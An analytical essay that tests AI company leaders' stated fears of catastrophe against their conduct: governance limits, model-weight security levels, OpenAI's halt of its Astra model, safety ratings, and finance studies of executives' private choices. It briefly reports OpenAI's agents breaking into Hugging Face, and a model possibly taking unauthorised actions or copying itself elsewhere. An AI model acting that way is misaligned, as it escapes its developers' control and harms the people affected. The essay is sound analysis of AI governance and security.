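Anthropic's conduct since February 2026 has been more cautious than its amended policy might suggest. Two months after dropping the pledge, it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. In the October prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, it was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but not to slow down by itself. Then Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. (Pretraining is the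 first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.)

The six-week delay is better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than the old pledge was, because Anthropic gave up time it could have used to get ahead. But the delay is less useful to everyone else, because a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to do it again.

### Conviction or recruitment

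Founders had reason to create these limits if they believed in the danger, or if they needed to hire people who did. A new AI laboratory in 2015 had trouble matching Google's pay, but it could offer researchers an important mission and a promise that no shareholder would own the result. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, had to persuade safety-minded colleagues and donors that their company would be different. Such limits could also reassure customers, and OpenAI itself presents the recapitalisation as a way to raise capital and attract talent.

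If founders adopted these limits only to help with recruitment, they would prefer ones that sound strict but don't constrain them until much later. The profit cap, the promise to help a rival and the pledge of 20% of OpenAI's compute all fit. The nonprofit's power to dismiss Altman fits less well, because the board did remove him, if only for a few days, and by 2024 the structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The emails that OpenAI's founders sent each other are probably better evidence of their original motives than the structures are.

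A founder can also have both motives. Someone who believes AI is dangerous still has to hire researchers, and he most wants to hire those who share his fears.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | Who could loosen it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | foundation's board; California through the courts | foundation's board, after warning the attorney general | in force |
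| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI, with its investors | dropped in the 2025 recapitalisation |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI | OpenAI | in the charter, but not in the 2026 principles |
| Microsoft's loss of rights at AGI | OpenAI, later with an independent panel | OpenAI and Microsoft together | dropped April 2026 |
| Trust's control of Anthropic's board | trustees | founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | in force |
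| Anthropic's pledge to pause alone | Anthropic | Anthropic | dropped February 2026 |

The limits still in force are the ones that someone outside the company's management can enforce, although six cases are too few to prove much. People who benefited from loosening a limit usually loosened it when they could do so on their own.

The leaders may have believed in the danger even though they loosened the limits, because keeping the limits became far more expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a founder keeps a limit when it costs him $100 million a year and drops it when it costs $5 billion. We learn only that the limit was worth something between those amounts to him. Suppose also that we start with a 50% probability that he believes in the danger, and that 30% of believers and 10% of sceptics would have created a nonprofit able to dismiss them. If he creates one, the probability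 rises to 75%. If 80% of believers and 95% of sceptics would later loosen its limits under pressure from rivals, then his loosening them lowers the probability only to 72%.

The leaders would find it harder to explain why the limits didn't also become more valuable to them. They say that dangerous AI is much closer than it was, and a person who grows more worried should be willing to give up more for protection. A sincerely worried leader could still drop a limit if he thought it no longer protected anyone. A pause by the only company near a dangerous threshold might prevent a catastrophe, but if five companies were near it, a pause by one might only delay the catastrophe by a few weeks.

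Leaders who gave up their own limits for that reason should want a rule that binds all five. Republic World reports that Amodei called for legislation on November 30, 2026, that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. OpenAI has moved further from its earlier position. After the Hugging Face break-in, it urged Governor Newsom to strengthen California's SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained both.

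Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. This is far stronger than the 2018 promise to assist a rival, but it likewise requires OpenAI to give up little while nobody has built a superintelligence.

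Competition can explain why Altman wants shared limits before he slows down much further, but not why most of the OpenAI foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. Giving the foundation a mostly separate board would take no computing power and cause no delay, unless its directors decided that a launch was too dangerous. Altman may fear superintelligence and still see no need for such a board if he trusts himself to recognise the danger, but a founder who also feared his own incentives would have wanted one long ago.

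## Protection of model weights against theft

A board that can block a launch gives little protection if somebody outside the company can copy the model's weights. The thief could remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and use it without the company monitoring him. He would also pay very little, since he would only need to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a leading model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. An executive who thinks a model could help someone kill millions of people should therefore guard its weights as governments guard weapons, even if that slows his company down.

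### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and described five levels of security. Each level should stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Cost in time and convenience |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | small, because modern software and cloud services provide much of the protection |
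| SL2 | professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | good standard practice, applied everywhere without gaps |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | fewer people can use the weights, and only through restricted software |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | much larger losses of productivity and convenience, and perhaps redesigned data centres |
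| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, and years of preparation |

The attackers in the last two rows differ greatly in scale. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, describes an SL4 attack as involving about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. An SL5 attack may involve about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

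SL5 comes closest to how states guard weapons, since it requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret American intelligence. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from the AI companies, has since published a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It would require a company to cut its development network off from all outside networks. Each group of computers with direct access to the weights would have to stay in a single building, and staff would carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

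A weapons laboratory can work in isolation, but an AI company sells a product that customers all over the world use through the internet. Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, who worked on the RAND study, makes this point in the talk *The AI Security Landscape*. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how much the upper levels would achieve. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A leader who holds either opinion might decide against aiming for SL5, whatever he thinks a stolen model could do.

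### What the companies have promised

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the ASL-2 security standard covers opportunistic thieves and ASL-3 covers sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. The company adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not yet established that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing while its best model still didn't require the stricter standard. We would expect a worried company to behave this way.

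But Anthropic narrowed the standard that same month. ASL-3 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly the most skilled employees working for a foreign government. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change described as minor in Anthropic's list of revisions. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later described ASL-3 as having proved feasible, but the company had implemented only the narrower version.

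If Anthropic couldn't stop a skilled insider from stealing the weights, it could have delayed Opus 4 until it was able to. The revision suggests that its leaders thought a delay would be worse than accepting the risk from insiders. This is only weak evidence that their fears weren't real, because they could have expected real danger to come from later models.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the 2026 version of the policy recommends SL4 to the whole industry instead of committing Anthropic to reach it alone, although it doesn't lower any existing protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company's security must now protect against insiders. The policy also recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. A leader who let his own security team lock him out of the weights would show real distrust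 of himself, but so far the policy only recommends this safeguard.

Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. This argument is reasonable for theft, because someone who wants a dangerous model can steal it from whichever company guards it worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If one company eliminates its own risk, that falls only to 34%, but if all five cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 5%. The argument is much weaker for a company whose model can do things no rival's can, because a thief can't steal those capabilities from anyone else.

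The other two companies promised less. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in an essay linked to the RAND work that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. IFP also reported that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may protect its models better than it promises, but an executive who feared such an attack would have little reason to make such weak commitments.

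No company announces which level it has reached. In the talk *Security*, one of the SL5 Task Force's leaders guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) suggests that much of the difficult work remains. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most, and the ten most important areas include tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, which RAND had recommended developing two years earlier. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, so his employer would profit if those companies took the advice.

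Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that companies had to start immediately to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and specialised chips take years. They say companies will need SL5 most once AI can do AI research by itself, which they quote Amodei as saying may be only one or two years away. By his estimate, Anthropic could have the model that most needs SL5 before SL5 is possible. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also describes this as likely for the industry if nothing changes.

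The task force asks companies to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months, not to adopt it today. An executive unsure how soon the danger will arrive should find that option attractive, because it leaves his researchers free to work normally in the meantime. Ordering the buildings and chips now would be good evidence that he believes his forecast. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief both contributed to the draft, but lending staff is weaker evidence because it takes so few resources.

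Outsiders may not see a company's preparations against theft. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers about the company's defences. That is a good reason for secrecy, but a company could still let an independent team test its security and publish only the level it reached.

### What a business would buy anyway

A company that cared only about profit would still guard its weights, because they are worth billions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and that a theft would cost the company $15 billion, or 1% of Anthropic's value when it went public. The security is then worth $600 million a year to shareholders. If the chief executive also thinks a stolen model has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths, the expected harm from a theft, at $10 million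 a life, is $100 billion. The same security is then worth a further $4 billion a year to someone who counts all those deaths. Profit alone would justify a budget of $500 million, so spending that much isn't evidence that the executive fears such deaths, but a budget of $2 billion would be hard to explain without that fear.

As the companies become more valuable, commercial motives can explain larger security budgets. Outsiders can learn more from which attackers a company tries to stop. Criminals and industrial spies threaten profits directly, so we would expect a purely commercial company to aim for about SL3. It would also have some reason to aim higher, because a foreign government might give stolen weights to its own AI companies. But IFP points out that if a foreign government planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, the company would lose nothing in peacetime. Paying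 to prevent that would be better evidence of concern for the public.

How a company protects its old models can also help separate commercial motives from concern about danger. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaks of research ideas could lose a company its lead and make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire. A company has commercial reasons to protect the ideas behind its next model. The weights of a model it has stopped selling are worth little to it, but they could still help somebody make a biological weapon. Because keeping those weights safe is cheap, doing so is only modest evidence that executives believe in the danger, but neglecting it would be hard to reconcile with that belief.

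Competition gives leaders a reason to spend less on security. IFP argues that a company that invests heavily in security by itself falls behind rivals that don't. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team also blames incentives. But competition is a weaker excuse for neglecting security than for neglecting other precautions. If an executive builds dangerous AI because he thinks his company is more careful than the others, theft defeats his purpose by giving a less careful group the same model. He may therefore have to accept some delay to prevent it.

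### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI accepted such a delay in August 2026. Several days of tests on Astra had shown large advances in hacking, and on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities. The next day it stopped all internal work on the model except work that already met new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The requirements included isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights.

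Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the slowdown. Three days later, Axios suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first. Shortly before releasing Astra, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

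OpenAI made better security an explicit condition for continuing the work. It stopped on 7 August because it had learned that Astra might be dangerous. A company that only wanted to protect a trade secret would have had little reason to stop then, because the weights were already valuable. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had definitely crossed the threshold until 1 September.

Theft doesn't seem to have been the main worry, however. In its September account, OpenAI named two ways Astra could do severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. Most of the August requirements were better suited to containing the model than to stopping thieves. The two problems overlap, as Thiergart and colleagues note, because defences that stop a spy from removing the weights would also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

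OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had promised to halt development at the critical level, so continuing would have openly broken that promise a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident, according to Fortune. Even if that is true, another break-in would have badly damaged its reputation.

The halt also shows that OpenAI's security wasn't ready when the model was. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, so it had more than two and a half years to prepare for a model like Astra. An executive who was very afraid of such a model would probably have built the secure systems before training it, and would then have had to halt much less work. Altman may have become more worried when he saw the results, or he may have expected the capability to arrive later. Either way, the halt is better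 evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in August 2026 than of what they believed before.

### Giving the weights away

Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of a model is then pointless. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, notes that publishing weights lets organisations such as hospitals and banks run a model privately, but makes misuse harder to monitor. The company can't take the model back if somebody later discovers it is dangerous. Publishing the weights of a frontier model therefore looks like evidence that an executive doesn't think the model could help cause a catastrophe.

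Meta is a useful check on this reasoning because Zuckerberg's statements match his conduct. While Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, he was dismissing the idea that AI would soon pose an existential risk. Someone who knew only about the releases would have guessed his opinion correctly.

Keeping weights secret is only weak evidence that a company's leaders believe AI is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by charging for access to their models, so they would keep their best weights private even if their leaders thought the danger was imaginary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of leaders who believed in the danger would give away a frontier model, compared with 30% of sceptics. If we start with a 50% probability that a leader is a believer, giving the weights away lowers it to 14%, but keeping them private raises it only to 58%.

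Supporters of open release can reply that it improves safety, because independent researchers find faults faster when they can examine the weights, and because it is dangerous for a few companies to control the best AI. Mozilla made the second argument against SB 1047, and Altman's 2026 case for giving many people access to AGI is close to it. An executive could publish his company's weights and still sincerely give a high p(doom) if he feared a tyrant monopolizing AI more than a terrorist obtaining a copy.

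This defence of publishing model weights is strongest for models that can't yet help anyone kill on a large scale, because researchers can then study them at little risk. It is weaker for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because researchers could study it inside the company or in a secure government laboratory, and a government could prevent a monopoly by requiring companies to license their models to several rivals with strong security. We would therefore expect an executive who believed in the dangers of both mass killing and monopoly to publish some models, withhold others, and decide in advance which capabilities he would never release.

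## Comparison across companies

Zuckerberg doubted that AI would soon threaten humanity, and Meta published its model weights. If leaders generally act on what they say about the danger, those who state the highest odds of catastrophe should run the most careful companies. Outsiders can check this prediction because several groups grade the companies' precautions.

### How the raters grade the companies

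The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people to find flaws in its models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. The experts graded against fixed standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each of six domains, then averaged the domains into an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

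| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

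SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the companies' frontier safety frameworks. Its own researchers score each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, when the framework doesn't mention a principle, to 100%, when its treatment is exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

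*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the exercise for 12 companies. Anthropic again came first, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. The researchers warn that companies may not do what their documents promise.

A third rating, from Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025), gives a fifth of its weight to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. Anthropic scored 3% on that part and xAI 2%.

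The three ratings aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's records for its list of safety research, though the institute's own experts did the grading. All three ratings put Anthropic first, but this is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate investigations.

### Stated odds and grades

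| Leader and company | Stated odds | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 35% | 27% |
| Musk, xAI | 10–20% | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 18% | 3% |
| Altman, OpenAI | none, but signed the extinction statement | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | none, but signed the extinction statement | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
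| Zuckerberg, Meta | none, and has played down the risk | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 22% | 5% |

The winter figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

A rough ranking of the leaders by stated concern puts Amodei first, Musk second, Altman and Hassabis tied for third, and Zuckerberg last. The rank correlation between this order and the companies' grades is 0.36 for summer 2026 and 0.67 for winter 2025, where 1 would be an exact match and about 0 would mean no relationship. Randomly shuffling the five grades would produce a correlation at least that high about 32% of the time for 2026 and about 13% of the time for 2025. Leaving out xAI raises the 2026 correlation to 0.95, so the result depends too much on one company to establish a general rule.

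Adding more companies doesn't help much, because most of their leaders have said little about the risk. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", and Mistral came last of the nine with 0.33. That fits the idea that beliefs guide conduct. But Mistral didn't answer the survey, and the company, which lets people download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The head of the Chinese company Z.ai signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, but Z.ai got an F for existential safety.

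It also isn't always clear whose beliefs a company's grade should reflect. Hassabis has said that the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change, while Sundar Pichai, who runs all of Google, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. The experts complained that Google's political behavior doesn't match what Hassabis tells the public.

### What the graders reward

One of the institute's indicators is whether leaders talk publicly about extreme risks, and its evidence includes the odds stated by Amodei (25%) and Musk (10–20%). The grades therefore partly reflect the stated odds, so the two would correlate somewhat even if the odds had no effect on conduct. This contribution to the grades is probably small. If the experts weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this one would raise a company's overall score by only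 0.07. By comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, and Meta leads xAI by 0.67.

Dropping the information-sharing domain from the Future of Life Institute's grades leaves the order of the five companies unchanged. Disclosure in general matters much more, because the other domains also depend on it. The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they rarely reveal it. A careful company that publishes little could therefore get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot.

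The effect is visible in xAI's fall between the two editions. If the letter grades are converted back into numbers, about three-quarters of the fall comes from governance and information sharing. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey. Nearly half of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, and so do three of the four governance indicators. The company may have stopped answering questions without becoming less careful. But a 35-question survey takes little effort to fill in, so declining to do it suggests xAI's management cared little about outside scrutiny.

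The Future of Life Institute also collected its evidence before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so its grades can't reflect the pauses that followed or Anthropic's six-week delay in the autumn.

### Musk's odds and xAI's grades

xAI got only a D in winter 2025, when it was still answering the survey, so missing paperwork alone doesn't explain its low grades. In SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, xAI came last of six companies with 0 out of 5, according to TIME. The institute's experts later found no sign of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a framework with risk thresholds, but it has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one, and nobody has clear authority to make that decision. Some of the low grade is unrelated to extinction, because the F for current harms largely reflects reports that people used Grok to make sexual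 images of children and to undress people in photographs.

Musk told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all", yet his company xAI got an F in governance. This contrast may be partly because xAI was founded only in 2023 and has been trying to catch up with older rivals. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were behind tended to take more risks. But competition is a poor excuse, because giving somebody the authority to stop a launch, or publishing a whistleblowing policy, would hardly slow xAI down.

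The low grades are good evidence that Musk's stated odds have little influence on how xAI operates, and weaker evidence that he doesn't believe them. A better defence of his sincerity is his fatalism about the race, since someone who thinks he can't change the outcome may see no point in precautions. But fatalism is a weak reason not to supervise Grok, because no rival controls what Grok does.

Meta offers a rough idea of how much safety work a company does when its leader isn't especially afraid of extinction. Law and reputation both push it to do some. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, and that developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Meta has also faced a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Under these pressures, it got a D+. xAI did worse, so if Musk's fear made xAI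 more careful, the effect was too small to lift it to Meta's level. However, Meta is much larger and richer, and can more easily afford the lawyers and staff who write safety documents.

### Amodei's odds and Anthropic's grades

Anthropic is the best evidence for a connection between stated odds and conduct. Amodei has given the highest odds of the five leaders, and his company came first in all three ratings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both older than Anthropic, so age can't explain its lead.

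Existential safety is the domain closest to what the executives' stated odds are about. It covers a company's strategy for preventing a catastrophe, its monitoring of its own models, and its safety research. Amodei's Anthropic and Altman's OpenAI both got a D+ in this domain, so none of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from it. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both got an F. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

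Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance, current harms and information sharing. Its customer base may explain part of that lead. Companies that offer chatbots to the public are more exposed to harm involving vulnerable users, and the experts held alleged suicides and other deaths against OpenAI and Google. Anthropic relies more on business customers, who may also ask for detailed safety documents before they buy.

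The companies differ less on expensive precautions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Yet their leaders disagree about how much danger there is, with Amodei at the high end and Zuckerberg at the low end. None of the nine companies tested its graded model in a human uplift trial, which measures whether people with access to a model get better at causing harm than people without it. Almost none let an independent body review its safety tests. If Amodei's higher estimate of the risk made him willing to sacrifice much more than other leaders, we would expect Anthropic to stand out most on steps like these. Its refusal to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale is the kind of costly difference to look for, but an average of 37 indicators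 can easily hide a single decision.

### Leaders' beliefs or their employees'

Researchers, rather than the chief executive, run a company's dangerous-capability tests and write its safety framework. Those who fear a catastrophe may insist on precautions that the chief executive would have skipped, and they can leave for a competitor if the company refuses. Employees' beliefs could therefore produce the pattern in the grades even if the leaders' beliefs had no effect.

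The signatures on the extinction statement give this explanation some support. The Future of Life Institute lists four senior signatories from Anthropic, three each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two co-founders of xAI, and none from Meta. That order matches the winter 2025 grades exactly, whereas Musk's place in the order of stated odds does not match them. But the list covers only a handful of prominent people, and by summer 2026 Meta had overtaken xAI in the grades. A survey of each company's whole research staff would be a much better test.

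Changes at Meta come closer to separating the two explanations, because Zuckerberg stayed while the people below him changed. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist who had argued against fears of extinction, left in November 2025. Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. Before joining, he co-wrote a paper warning that such systems could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. Meta then expanded its safety framework to cover loss of control, and its overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

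Meta's improvement is smaller than its rise from sixth place to fourth suggests. Meta would have reached fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai fell below that score. The institute had also added two indicators and one expert since the previous edition, and new laws were about to require much of what Meta wrote. Zuckerberg may have changed his own mind too, since he chose Wang.

OpenAI's record fits the staff explanation less well. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety researchers had left by August 2024, yet OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings between October 2024 and July 2025. Written policies can stay in place after the people who wrote them leave, so a rating based on documents may be slow to reflect the loss of safety staff.

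Leaders also influence what their employees believe by deciding whom to hire and promote. Amodei and his co-founders built Anthropic around people who shared their fears, so even if employees are responsible for its good grades, he deserves some of the credit. By now, though, he would probably have to keep up many of these precautions to retain his researchers, whatever he privately thought. Anthropic's grades therefore reveal less about his beliefs than they would if his employees didn't care. Musk appears to face much less such pressure, since xAI has no safety team that outsiders can find. xAI's grades probably reflect his own priorities more directly.

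## Studies of executives' private financial choices

A leader's personal financial choices depend more on him alone than his company's safety grades do, because staff, customers and regulators also affect the grades. Finance researchers have therefore studied the homes and share options of bankers and chief executives to find out what they believed while their pay rewarded optimism.

### Mortgage bankers' own homes

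After the American housing market crashed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that the bankers who had bundled home loans into bonds knew a crash was coming and carried on for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the bankers' own homes. Bankers who expected a crash had good reason to keep their own money out of housing, even if they were paid to sell mortgage bonds.

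The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006. Securitisation turns loans into bonds, and these managers traded and priced mortgage bonds, so they worked closer to the loans than their chief executives did. The researchers compared them with 400 analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar financial firms, and their pay also rose during the boom. Public records showed which homes each of the 1,200 people owned between 2000 and 2010.

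Managers who knew a crash was near should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least bought fewer than other people. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners.

| Transaction | Group | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | securitisation managers | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | analysts | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| | lawyers | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | securitisation managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
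| | analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| | lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The managers sold slightly less often than the analysts and bought more often than either group. Most of the single-year differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest is in 2005, when the managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and whether they already owned several homes. In 2004–2005 the gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, although the bubble was much bigger in California.

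Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers had timed their trades better than these counts suggest, for example by buying early and selling near the peak. By the end of 2010, the managers' trades had left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, and they had lost more from trading than the analysts had. Managers whose firms sold mortgage bonds did worse than those whose firms bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known the bonds were bad.

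The researchers found no sign that the managers expected their bonuses to stop. Large bonuses might have tempted even a worried manager to buy, but one who expected them to stop should have bought a cheaper home relative to his income. The average price the managers paid instead rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income during the boom, much like the rise from 2.9 to 3.1 among analysts. The managers also did not make smaller down payments, which would have shifted more of the risk to lenders.

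The study has two important limits. The researchers couldn't see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have used those to bet against housing. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so their own housing choices don't show what they thought of the riskiest loans.

### Pessimists who bought homes anyway

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* objects that people who were certain of a crash bought homes too. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on the crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. He never lived in it, and he sold it for just over $5 million.

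The comparison groups partly answer this objection. Rich people, including analysts and lawyers, like large houses whatever they expect prices to do, so that preference doesn't explain why the managers bought more. Paulson could also afford to lose money on a townhouse because he stood to make far more from the crash. A mid-level manager with much of his wealth in his home could less easily absorb such a loss.

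But if expecting a crash hardly changes whether people buy homes, the managers' purchases are only weak evidence that they didn't expect one. The study can detect a modest effect because it averages over hundreds of people. The previous section compared only five AI leaders, and we could infer little about one leader's beliefs from the purchase of a mansion, just as we can infer little about Paulson's from his townhouse.

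### Options held too long

Other researchers have studied chief executives' share options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. The options typically last ten years, and an executive can usually exercise all of them after four. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious one should exercise the options before they expire and invest the money elsewhere.

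*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) classifies a chief executive as overconfident if he ever kept an option to buy company shares at a fixed price into its final year, when the share price at the start of that year was at least 40% above the fixed price. If he could buy at $100, the shares had to be worth at least $140. The 40% threshold comes from a model of an executive with a risk aversion of 3 and 67% of his wealth in the company's shares.

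By this measure, about 20% of chief executives were overconfident in data from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in more recent data. Part of the increase may be because companies granted far more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to hold one too long. The measure is also unreliable for individuals. When Malmendier and Tate calculated it from two databases that should have given the same answer, the correlation between the results was only 0.56.

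An executive might also hold his options because he knows something good about the company that investors don't. Malmendier and Tate argue that such knowledge doesn't explain their results. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the measure against detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options too long had many of the traits usually associated with overconfidence, including lower general ability. This supports Malmendier and Tate's argument, although less able executives may also manage their options badly.

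The measure is hard to apply to AI leaders because it reflects confidence in the share price. A founder who keeps every share may think there is a 25% chance that AI ends in catastrophe and also that his company will be worth a fortune if it doesn't.

### When no investment pays off

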